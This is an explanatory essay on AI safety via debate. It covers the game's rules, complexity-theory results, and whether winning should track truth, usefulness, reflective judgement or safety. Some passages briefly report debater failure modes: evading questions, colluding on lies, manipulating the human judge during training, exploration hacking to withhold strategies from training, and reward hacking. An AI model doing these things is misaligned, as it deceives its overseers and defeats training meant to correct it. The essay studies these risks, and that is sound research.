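# What Winning a Debate Should Mean in AI Alignment: Truth, Usefulness, Considered Judgement or Safety

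## The debate game and what it leaves undefined

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot work out, or even check, for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, each answer a question and then take turns arguing about it. A judge, either a person or a model trained to imitate one, picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, described the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as an approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value. They wrote that whether it works depends partly on experiments and partly on "theoretical questions about the meaning of AI alignment". One of those questions is what should make an answer deserve to win.

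### Answers that nobody can check

Most ways of teaching an AI system what people want need a person who can do the task, or who can at least recognise when it has gone well. A person can label a photograph and let the system copy the label. Few people can do a backflip, but anyone can watch a simulated robot attempt one and say which attempt looked better. Both methods fail when the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The employer will get lazy, wrong answers that look good. Much weaker systems already do something similar. *Writeup* mentions an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip the human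 evaluator watched.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the field's term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how to reward the right behaviour in a system whose work people cannot efficiently judge, even when the system gives a justification.

One remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws in the first one's answers. But a claimed flaw may be as hard to assess as the answer itself. If it isn't a real flaw, someone has to explain what is wrong with the criticism, and so on. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that this stack of explanations of explanations had long struck him as ridiculous. He changed his mind because of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. If each layer has to find flaws in the layer before it, the stack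 becomes a two-player game, and machine learning had just become very good at those.

### The rules

Irving and colleagues give the simplest version of the game in five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
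5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

The debate game is zero-sum, so whatever helps one debater, usually called Alice, hurts the other, Bob, by the same amount. When the outcome is a win or a loss, their probabilities of winning add up to one. Bob therefore has no reason to ignore a flaw in Alice's answer. Graded scores can replace win and loss without changing this. Because people have limited time to judge debates, a model can learn from a sample of human verdicts and then judge most of the debates. The same network can play both sides, which keeps the debaters matched in strength.

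Training plays the game over and over and adjusts the debaters towards whatever wins. The hope is that it ends at an equilibrium: a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing its own. Write W(A, B) for the probability that Alice wins, averaged over the training questions, when Alice plays strategy A and Bob plays strategy B. The pair is an equilibrium if, for every alternative A′ and B′,

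W(A′, B) ≤ W(A, B) ≤ W(A, B′).

The left-hand inequality means that Alice cannot improve her chances by switching strategies, and the right-hand one means that Bob cannot lower her chances by switching his. As Buhl and colleagues point out, a strategy here is a whole policy, a rule for what to say in any debate rather than a plan for a single one. One player still loses each debate at equilibrium.

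Good play in this game depends entirely on what the judge rewards, and nothing in the definition requires the judge to reward truth. If the judge always picked the answer that came first in the alphabet, the game would still have an equilibrium, and debaters asked where to go on vacation would name somewhere like Aachen.

Once training is over, nobody has to hold the debate. Irving and colleagues stop after step 2 and take the opening answer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains that a debater free to defend any position will, in the limit of training, defend the one most likely to win, so a user need only ask for the first debater's position. The attacks that the answer would face have already influenced the choice. There are more thorough ways to use the system. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that one could run a thousand simulated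 debates on the same question and let the model of the judge score them, or that a person who cared about the question could sit as judge and learn the reasons. Taking the opening answer requires less effort, but the user sees no argument for it, and any good property it has must come from training.

### Alaska or Bali

The running example in Irving and colleagues' paper is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska. This answer is hard to assess by itself, because a better one may exist. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of this and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again.

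The debate ends when one debater does not believe that any further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels sure. The judge may well have felt sure after Bali and again after the passport, and was missing something both times.

Most of the subject never comes up. Nobody mentions Bali's beaches, or that it is February, or that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. Irving and colleagues picture every argument, reply and counter-reply that could bear on a question as a branching tree, the full argument tree, of which one debate follows a single path. With strong players the single path is evidence about the whole tree. An amateur who cannot evaluate individual moves in Go can still get a fair idea of which of two professionals is better by watching one game. (In a mathematical idealisation, the same shortcut lets a judge with modest computing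 power settle problems far beyond its own reach.)

Suppose that Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii. Under the rules she should lose, because switching concedes that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. If Hawaii is the best of the three places, this would be a bad way to settle one person's travel plans, but it makes sense as training. A debater that keeps losing with Alaska learns to open with a destination that Bob cannot beat, and if that is Hawaii, the trained system will answer Hawaii. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, a debate of two moves is enough, because every opening except the best one loses to a better one.

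Beth Barnes made the same distinction in an interview with Daniel Filan on the alignment podcast AXRP. Winning a debate is evidence for the winner's answer only if the other side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. If the game is run once, with debaters not trained for it, there is no particular reason to believe the winner.

### Lies and mistakes

The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Part of the intuition is that an opponent needs only one successful objection to defeat a false answer. If the claim is true, they hope that at every equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that some version of the usual training methods will find such an equilibrium, at least approximately, and that the debaters will be about as capable as systems trained with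 no safety measures.

Irving and colleagues say that the central claim is empirical and has to be tested in each setting, because it depends on the judge and the kind of question. Early experiments by Barnes and colleagues, in which people played the debaters, gave reason for caution. In free-form debates, the dishonest player could often escape by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or steering the exchange away from the weak part of the argument. Barnes and colleagues took this as a reason to redesign the rules.

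Read strictly, the claim is also about lies, meaning statements the speaker believes to be false. Suppose Bob learned from old web pages that an expedited passport takes two weeks, but the passport office has since slowed to eight. Bob's statement that it takes two weeks is honest, because Bob believes it, but incorrect. An advantage for whoever refutes lies would not by itself be enough to expose this error, since Alice may have learned from the same pages.

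### What the judge should reward

Irving and colleagues propose to instruct the judge in ordinary language, for instance that the winner is the debater who said "the most useful true thing". Elsewhere they describe what they expect from optimal play as "honest, aligned information", which is a different standard. A judge who follows the instruction looks for truth and usefulness, but has no guidance on how to weigh one against the other. Honesty concerns the speaker's beliefs, which the judge cannot see, and "aligned" is itself the term that needs explaining.

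Irving and colleagues also concede that they have "no a priori definition of honesty". They consider softening the contest by rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but object that, without such a definition, the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent. So they keep the contest and rely on Alice to expose Bob. That is sensible, but it uses a procedure in place of a definition and gives no way to tell whether the procedure has produced the right result.

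Other writers word the aim differently. Barnes and colleagues want "correct and helpful answers". Hubinger looks for advice that is honest, cooperative and helpful. Buhl and colleagues write about honesty throughout but define it as giving correct answers, so by their definition Bob, with his outdated passport information, would be dishonest. The choice of words hardly matters on an easy question, but it does when an answer is true but unhelpful ("somewhere with a bed") or sincere but wrong.

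### Answer, debater, transcript, training process

Some of the confusion arises because the word "aligned" can describe several things. The simplest is the answer, which may be all the user ever receives. One can ask whether "Bali" is a good answer without knowing anything about the system that produced it.

The debater is the trained system that will go on to answer other questions, and a system can give good answers for bad reasons. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that a debater trained on such a rich task might end up with separate goals, and that "maybe winning the game is not exactly aligned". He wanted tools for inspecting a debater's internal workings, so that one debater could point to what the other was thinking as well as what it said. The rules also affect whether a debater has to lie. The 2018 game lets both debaters defend the same answer, so neither has to. In the version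 that Hubinger analyses, the second debater must defend its second choice, so it argues for things it does not believe, even when the resulting answer is excellent.

A transcript can be bad even when the answer is good. If Bali wins the vacation debate, and deserves to, the transcript still contains Alice's misleading statement about the passport. Conversely, every statement may be accurate but the answer poor, because neither debater mentioned a better option, Hawaii. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the other debater has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. This rule protects the quality of the transcript but yields fewer answers.

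Irving and colleagues warn that the training process "could be unsafe even if the final equilibrium is aligned". They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to catch lies because neither is lying, so one can start lying again and win. A strong system might also try to manipulate the human judge during training. Buhl and colleagues add exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying a winning strategy so that training will not reinforce it. Training may then fail to reach the equilibrium that the argument for debate relies on.

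The standard terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" cover part of this ground. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined outer alignment as the match between the loss function, the score that training optimises, and the programmers' intended goal. Inner alignment is the match between that score and the objective that the trained system pursues, if it pursues one. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its training score is the same either way.

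Debate is outer-aligned if the behaviour that earns the most reward in training is the desired behaviour. Hubinger holds that this depends on whether honest, cooperative, helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win. He calls that "a very open question", since some positions may be easier to defend than others whether or not they are true. The rules and the judge determine which behaviour wins, but the five steps do not specify which behaviour is desired. Until somebody names the target property, the property that a winning answer should have, no experiment can establish whether debate is outer-aligned.

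The literature contains four standards for a winning answer. The first is that the answer is true, which is what Buhl and colleagues mean by honest. The second is that it is the most useful of the true answers, as in the instruction to the judge. The third is that it is the answer the judge would reach after hearing every argument and counterargument. In a Future of Life Institute interview, Irving called this aim reflective equilibrium (unrelated to a game's equilibrium), the conclusion of a person who had thought about the question for a very long time. The fourth is that the answer is safe to act on, meaning that any remaining errors cannot add up to unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues apply this standard to an AI system doing research inside an AI company. Irving is an author of both papers and the guest in the interview, so the four standards do not belong to separate camps.

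## First view: the winner should be the true answer

A judge's belief doesn't change which answer is true. There are six prime numbers up to 16, even if the judge believes there are seven. How long the passport office takes doesn't depend on the judge's belief either, although nobody can work it out by thinking alone. If the winning answer should be the true one, we can define a failed debate exactly, as one where the judge picks one answer and the facts support another.

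This independence from the judge is the best argument for truth as the target property. A theorist can define the correct answer separately from the rules of the game, then try to prove that good play leads to it. An experimenter can run debates on questions with known answers, hide the answers from the judge and count the correct verdicts, as Irving and colleagues did with images of handwritten digits. Neither would make sense if the right answer were whatever the judge picked, because every verdict would then be correct, including those of the judge who always prefers the alphabetically first destination.

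### Problems a judge can solve, check or referee

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, to find out what debate could achieve in principle. H reads the question and what the debaters have written, and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. It never makes a mistake, but it has to be fast.

In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require, a program is by convention "fast" if it runs in polynomial time. This means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. If the steps grow as the cube, doubling the input's length multiplies them by eight, while under exponential growth a single extra digit can double them.

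P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes has a short proof that a polynomial-time program can check. One example is whether the variables in a long logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding such a setting, but checking one is easy.

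PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Memory can be reused, so a small amount is enough for a very long computation. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits takes about 10^30 steps to run through all its values. A computer can also work out who wins a board game with a modest limit on turns by trying every line of play one at a time and storing only the current one. PSPACE contains all of P and NP, and most researchers believe that it is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

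Debate climbs from P to PSPACE by adding moves. With no debaters, the judge simply computes H(q) for the question q, which gives P. If Alice may make one statement x, the answer is yes whenever some x makes H(q, x) equal 1, which gives NP. Now let Bob reply with a statement y. The answer is yes if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

"There is" stands for Alice's move, because she needs only one good statement. "For every" stands for Bob's, because her statement has to hold up against any reply. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the line. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that can be written this way make up the class PSPACE. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the correct answer.

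The proof is short because it relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a chain of this kind ending in a polynomial-time check. If the correct answer is yes, the chain is true, so Alice has an opening move, and a response to each of Bob's replies, that force the judge to output 1. If the correct answer is no, Bob can always force a 0. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful players persuading a polynomial-time checker to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981, decades before the plan to use it to train AI systems.

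*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why every PSPACE problem takes this form. A computer with little memory may run for an exponential number of steps, but a short description captures everything it has stored at any moment. Alice claims that the run ends in "yes" and describes the memory halfway through. Bob says which half of the run he disputes, Alice describes the memory at the midpoint of that half, and so on. For a run of 2^100 steps, 100 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check.

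Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate how much of the transcript the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of the judge's own checking computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge reads Bob's pointer and the three values involved. If the check has m elementary steps, the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits. For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of around 20 bits, which is just log₂ of a million. A check with a trillion steps would bring the bound to about 43 bits, which is still tiny. Their guarantee is that the "honest" debater can always win, where "honest" means arguing for the correct answer, whatever the debater believes.

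### A debate about primes

Counting primes illustrates the method. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16, and the judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test them all. Since 16 is not prime, the debaters can work with the range from 0 to 15. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She has to state how many of her primes are in each half of the range, and Bob names a half where her count is wrong. They then repeat the procedure on that half.

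| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice splits it | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge confirms that Alice's numbers add up at each stage and then tests one number. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses.

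Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming five in the lower half, but at least one half must be wrong if the two add up to a wrong total. If she had answered six, Bob would have had no false claim to attack, because she could have split every range correctly, down to single numbers. Her best opening answer is therefore the true count.

The number of challenges depends on how many digits the numbers have. Counting the primes up to 2^100 takes 100 challenges by the debaters and one primality test by the judge, whereas the best direct method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^50 steps.

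Alice loses if she says that 15 is prime, even if she sincerely believes it, so this game rewards correct answers and not merely honest ones. Bob, however, has to know which half is false. Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed part of an argument may take far more computation than producing the argument. This is a serious obstacle for real systems, though not for debaters with unlimited computing power.

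Irving and colleagues call all this "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude that, in theory, the judge's limited ability need not be the bottleneck.

### Debates about facts

A computer with enough time could count the primes without observing the world, but it could not find out how long it takes to get a passport. This difference matters because the advantage of AI systems over people is likely to lie less in raw computation than in having learned facts that people have not, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues.

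Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debates about questions of fact. Their model has a set of possible worlds with probabilities, a set of possible questions and answers, and some tests, called experiments, that the judge can easily run. It also has a function τ (tau) that measures how far an answer is from the truth in a given world. A correct answer scores 0. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question might score 1, and for "How far is the Moon?" the score could be the size of the error.

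The designer of the debate chooses the rest: which answers are legal, what the debaters may say, when they stop, which experiment the judge runs and how the rewards work. Kovařík and Carey let the judge's character affect several of these choices but not τ, so a biased judge can change who wins but not which answer is true.

The game follows the 2018 rules, except that both debaters see the actual world, they pick their answers simultaneously, and the judge runs one experiment before scoring the answers. The answer with the higher score becomes the outcome, and its τ value is the debate error. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium gives an error of zero in every possible world, and ε-truth-promoting if the error never exceeds ε. This is a demanding test, since a single equilibrium with too large an error fails it.

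Their results concern a simple version called feature debate. A world is an endless list of numbers, its features, and the question asks for some quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features, on the grounds that the opponent could expose a lie and the judge could check and punish it. The judge starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly on each revealed feature, but does not ask why a debater chose to reveal it. Alice's score is

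|judge's final estimate − Bob's answer| − |judge's final estimate − Alice's answer|.

The truth does not appear in this formula. Alice does best by predicting what the judge will conclude, so her answer will be true only if the arguments lead the judge to the true answer.

They do so when the answer depends on no more than N features, since either debater can then reveal all of them alone. With even one more feature, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose ten coins lie in a row, all showing heads, and the judge thinks each was equally likely to land either way. The question is whether all ten show heads, and the debate has five rounds. The debater arguing for yes reveals five heads, while the opponent talks about coins in some other row. Five coins remain hidden, so the judge puts the probability of yes at (1/2)^5, or 1/32. Both debaters should therefore open with 1/32, although the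 true answer is 1 and neither has made a false statement about a coin.

If the question is now whether the number of heads is odd, the judge's probability stays at 1/2 while even one coin is hidden, and one debater always has a reason to leave it hidden. Kovařík and Carey also construct questions that reward stalling. A debater reveals an alarming fact that some other fact cancels out, and the opponent has to use up turns explaining it away.

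They suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting truth. Little or no change proves little, though, because in both coin debates the order makes no difference and the answers are still badly wrong.

Debate does much better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Kovařík and Carey give the example of weighing the pros and cons of a car, where independence is a reasonable approximation. Each argument shifts the judge's log odds by a fixed amount, whatever the judge has already heard, so the effects add up and the order of the arguments doesn't matter. Each debater uses the strongest points available, and only one opening answer is optimal.

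Suppose a debate is about whether a used car will last another five years. The judge starts at even odds, and each unit of evidence doubles the odds for the side it supports. There are three arguments in favour, worth 3, 2 and 1 units, and two against, worth 2 and 1. After two rounds the balance is 5 − 3 = 2 units in favour, which gives odds of four to one, or 80%. With all the evidence it would be 6 − 3 = 3 units, which gives eight to one, or about 89%. The judge is nine percentage points off because one weak argument went unheard. In general, the error in the log odds is the unheard evidence on one side minus the unheard evidence on the other. If debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can stop once the trailing side could not catch up even if all its remaining arguments were as strong as its last one.

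The "true answer" in this example is 89%, but the car will either last or it won't. For these debates, Kovařík and Carey measure how far an answer is from what an ideal reasoner would conclude from all the evidence. That is sensible, since no debater could do better, but it makes truth look much like a judgement reached after considering everything.

Their other favourable case is a judge with limited bandwidth. Each argument reveals only one binary digit of one feature, much as one might learn which city a person lives in before learning the street. Suppose the features also matter less and less, with the second counting at most half as much as the first, the third half as much again, and so on. A debater can then establish the leading digits of the most important features first. The bound on the error shrinks roughly exponentially with the square root of the number of rounds, so the answer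 is nearly right long before everything is known. (The last step of the published proof does not cover short debates, but the trend holds for long ones.)

### Every judge defines some truth

In their theorem, Irving and colleagues start with a problem and then choose a judge to suit it. In practice, we start with a human judge, who has whatever habits people have. Lechner and colleagues' model also starts with the judge. They first set the judge's decision rule, then define the true answer as the one that Alice can defend under that rule against every possible reply.

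If the judge were convinced that 15 is prime, Alice's claim of seven primes would survive all four of Bob's challenges, and by this definition seven would be the true answer. The definition is mathematically sound, but it makes truth depend on the judge, and truth was attractive because it didn't. The example also shows how little the PSPACE theorem proves about human judges. For every problem in PSPACE, some judge exists with whom optimal debate finds the truth, but nobody has shown that a human is such a judge for the questions people care about. Irving and colleagues concede that their theoretical judges make no errors, and they worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems right.

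Occasional wrong verdicts may also do more damage than expected. Lechner and colleagues treat debate as a learning process in which the debaters do not know the judge's rule and see only who won each round. For a problem on which the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, they construct cases where k wrong verdicts cause a number of wrong answers proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the supposedly correct answer after each guess, the long-run error rate can fall to the rate of wrong feedback.

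Even a perfect judge does not guarantee that training will find the winning strategy. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, Alice answers a single question by choosing one of two answers and one of two arguments. If she gives the sound argument, the judge rules for the true answer, whatever Bob replies. If she gives the empty one, which proves nothing, the judge goes along with Bob's reply. Bob can therefore beat her by objecting when she combines the false answer with the empty argument.

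But suppose Bob's training minimises only his losses in the worst case. In the worst case Alice always has the sound argument and Bob loses every round, so agreeing with her is as good as objecting by this criterion. If he agrees, Alice keeps winning with her false answer and never changes it. She starts with that combination one time in four, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, however long the training lasts. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided. With that change, the expected number of wrong answers over all of training is at most 1.5. They can show that this way of scoring Bob is better, but only because the correct answer is the same under both.

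### Scope or aim

Proponents of truth can reply that these failures limit where debate works but don't show that truth is the wrong aim. Kovařík and Carey build this reply into their statement of the design problem, which is to characterise the questions on which every optimal strategy gives only true answers. People should not use that debate to settle questions outside that set.

Irving and colleagues make a similar argument about human judges. They expect debate to work if judges are above some threshold of ability. If people fall below it, a majority vote of several judges, better instructions or more practice might help. If those fail, it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge.

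Debaters can also help mark the boundary by admitting ignorance, as long as they show it is justified. Imagine a debate, limited to 100 moves, about who wins a long board game. Alice says that 100 moves won't settle it. She and Bob test this by playing, with Bob trying to win within the limit and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins in time, Alice was wrong to plead ignorance. If he doesn't, she has established something true that the judge can verify. If debaters didn't have to justify pleading ignorance, they could do it about everything. Irving and colleagues admit that people would notice debaters who pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice one who should have done so and didn't.

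The reply is convincing on judge error and limited computing power. Calling 1/32 a bad answer about the coins assumes that the true answer is 1, so the example counts as a failure only if the winner should be the true answer. In practice, though, users need to recognise when they are outside the scope, which is difficult because the coin debates look orderly to the judge.

This view is less convincing for questions with many true answers or none. A debater asked to name a prime below 16 can give any of six correct answers, and τ, the deviation from the truth, is 0 for each of them. That is harmless with primes, but when the question is where to go on vacation, "somewhere with a bed" can be as true as a more useful answer. For the question of which restaurant to visit, Kovařík and Carey suggest that τ could measure how dissatisfied the person would be at each one. The mathematics allows this,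 but τ then measures how poorly a restaurant suits the person, not how far an answer is from the truth. Their question about which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial has no true answer until somebody decides what counts as a benefit.

"You would like this restaurant best" is often an ordinary truth about a person's tastes. But if the winner only has to be true, someone must word the question so precisely that only the helpful answer is true. Under Irving and colleagues' instruction to reward "the most useful true thing", the judge chooses the most helpful of the true answers instead.

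## Second view: the winner should be the most useful true answer

If only truth counts, a trivial answer such as "somewhere with a bed" may even have an advantage over one that names the right island. The judge cannot see the truth directly and has to rely on how well an answer stands up to attack, and an answer that claims very little is hard to attack. Rewarding truth alone could therefore teach debaters to state the obvious.

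Requiring only a true answer also lets the debater choose among the true answers. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal about tasks such as coding and research advice, warns that if many solutions satisfy a reward for honesty, a system may exploit its choice among them over time. For example, whenever it was asked for a hotel with a vacant room, it could name one from the same chain without lying. Requiring the most useful answer removes most of this freedom, since few hotels will tie as the most useful.

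### Three wordings and a condition

Irving and colleagues combine truth and usefulness in two slightly different ways. Under their sample instruction, the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing, while in their abstract the judge decides who gave "the most true, useful information". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, describes the winner as the player who contributed "the most true and useful statements".

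Suppose Alice makes only one point, which is true: the judge's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. Bob makes five accurate but minor points about Bali's beaches. Alice has said the most useful true thing, but a judge who counts statements will pick Bob. The writers probably didn't intend this difference, but debaters trained to win would find it anyway.

Under the sample instruction, the judge discards the false answers and then chooses the most useful of the rest. This rule is clear when the judge knows which answers are false, but the judge may be unsure. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that Hawaii is the best choice and practically certain about the bed. A judge who requires practical certainty has to choose the bed, while one who accepts 90% still needs to know what to do with a more useful answer that is only 60% likely to be true.

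Hubinger's condition for outer alignment is that honest, cooperative, helpful advice must be the strategy most likely to win. This condition concerns the whole game, not a single answer, and it can fail even when everybody agrees on which advice is helpful. For example, true arguments may be harder to defend when they have more parts, and useful advice often has many. If a travel plan rests on ten independent claims and Alice can defend each of them 95% of the time, she can defend the whole plan only about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for an answer that rests on one such claim.

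Better rules might reduce this handicap. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, the debaters should state how confident they are in each one. Bob can then attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated it. Hubinger hopes that cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent, will help. He also says the result depends on the questions, the judges and the length of the debate, so success with one kind of question might not carry over to another.

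Researchers can score correctness much more easily than usefulness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems and used an answer key to measure the results. Their judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. They think such methods are most needed for tasks such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between subjective values, which have no answer key.

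### When the judge can rank any two answers

Usefulness seems to require a judge who knows how good each answer is. In the 2018 paper's ranking argument, which uses a debate of two moves, the judge only has to say which of two destinations is better. Alice names a destination x and Bob a different destination y. Alice has an opening that always wins if

there is an x such that, for every other y, the judge prefers x to y.

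If the judge's preferences form a ranking with a single destination at the top, that destination is the only one the judge prefers to every alternative. Alice can learn to open with it even though the judge never sees the full list.

With 1,000 destinations, a judge working alone would need 999 comparisons to be sure of the best, but in the debate the judge makes only one. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method in which a person splits a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. If the person can only compare pairs, amplification would need about ten layers of subquestions for 1,000 destinations, because each layer halves the number remaining, whereas debate needs only two moves because Bob does the searching.

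Bob has to be good at picking rivals, though. "No destination suits this person better than Hawaii" is a yes-or-no claim, the kind that Li and colleagues' proofs cover, and a single better destination makes it false. Bob will name that destination if he knows of it, but if he has to pick rivals at random, he will find it in about one debate in a thousand, and Alice will win nearly all the others with the wrong answer.

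Another difficulty arises when training goes well. Alice opens with the best destination, and if Bob names it too, the judge has nothing to compare. On the AI Alignment Forum, abramdemski (2020) pointed out in *How should AI debate be judged?* that such ties provide no training signal. If the first speaker wins ties, Bob's best chance is to name something worse and make it sound plausible. A judge who knows this will favour the first speaker before hearing any arguments. Rohin Shah replied that one could keep drawing answers until the two differ, and abramdemski suggested hiding from the judge which debater answered first.

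### When the judge's preferences form a cycle

A judge who can choose between any two destinations may still have no consistent ranking of them. Suppose the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii. If Alice opens with Alaska, Bob says Bali. If she opens with Bali, he says Hawaii, and if she opens with Hawaii, he says Alaska. Bob can always reply with a destination the judge prefers, so his victory isn't evidence of how good his answer is.

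A sensible judge can have these preferences. Suppose the judge cares equally about surfing, price and travel time, and prefers whichever destination is better on two of the three.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfing | Hawaii | Bali | Alaska |
| Price | Bali | Alaska | Hawaii |
| Travel time | Alaska | Hawaii | Bali |

Bali beats Alaska on surfing and price, Hawaii beats Bali on surfing and travel time, and Alaska beats Hawaii on price and travel time.

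The problem extends to options worse than these three places. If Bob always finds the better reply, Alice loses whatever she says, so her reward gives her no reason to choose one opening over another. If we add a fourth option, a motorway rest stop that the judge likes less than the other three, Alice does no worse by opening with it than with Hawaii. The game then has an equilibrium in which she opens with the rest stop, and a user who takes her opening answer will be sent there.

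It would help here if the debaters answered simultaneously, which Irving and colleagues propose as a way to remove any advantage from speaking first or second. Choosing between Alaska, Bali and Hawaii would then be like playing rock, paper, scissors. If a tie counts as half a win, the only equilibrium is for each debater to name each of the three a third of the time. Neither debater names the rest stop, because it beats nothing. The user gets one of the three at random, which is tolerable if they are about equally good.

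Having the judge score each answer would remove the cycle. In the same Alignment Forum discussion, Vanessa Kosoy proposed that the judge state a probability p₁ that the first debater's answer is correct and a probability p₂ that the second's is. The first debater receives p₁ − p₂ and the second p₂ − p₁. The judge could rate usefulness in the same way. If Hawaii scores higher than Bali, and Bali higher than Alaska, then Hawaii must score higher than Alaska. But the judge would have to rate each answer by itself, which the ranking argument was supposed to make unnecessary, and give Hawaii the same score whatever the rival is.

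AI judges do have cyclic preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports them in all four sets of comparisons where OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo judged other models' outputs. They were generally more common when the models were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was more inconsistent throughout, perhaps because it could not distinguish good outputs from bad ones and relied on its biases instead. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier researchers tried six prompt templates and got only limited improvement.

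Both judges are old models, and they compared finished outputs without hearing a debate, so their error rates are weak evidence about a current judge. The link between errors and closeness in quality is mildly reassuring, since a wrong choice between two nearly equal answers does little harm. But when the debaters answer in turn, a cycle among the best few answers is enough to remove Alice's reason to avoid the bad ones.

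### Admitting ignorance

Sometimes the judge cannot choose between two destinations. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice arguing that nobody can answer the vacation question with confidence, because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets in the judge's mind. If the judge can't stand the cold, for instance, Alaska's glaciers won't make up for the loss of Bali's warmth. If Bob can't find such an advantage, Alice should win.

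If the winner only has to be true, "this can't be settled" is as good as any other true answer. If it also has to be useful, "this can't be settled" should beat a confident but unsupported answer and lose to an informative answer that Alice or Bob can defend.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the difference with small game trees. In a simplified version, two players, Max and Min, take turns. Each ending has a number, which Max wants to be high and Min wants to be low. The value V is the number they reach if both play perfectly. Alice says V is at most 4 and plays as Min, while Bob plays as Max. The debate is limited to two moves, one by Max and then one by Min.

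In one tree, Min can end the game at 4 if Max goes left and at 2 if Max goes right. Min never has to enter the longer lines of play. Alice can prove her claim in two moves, and Bob loses if he says the question is too hard.

In a modified game, the left side lets Min either end the game at 10 or continue to a third move, where Max gets 5. The right side still ends at 2. With perfect play, Max goes left, Min continues, and V is 5. Alice's claim is false, but Bob can't prove that in two moves, because after he goes left, Alice continues and time runs out. He can prove that two moves are too few, because Alice can only finish in time by taking the 10, which refutes her own claim. An admission of ignorance is therefore the most informative answer anyone can establish within the limit.

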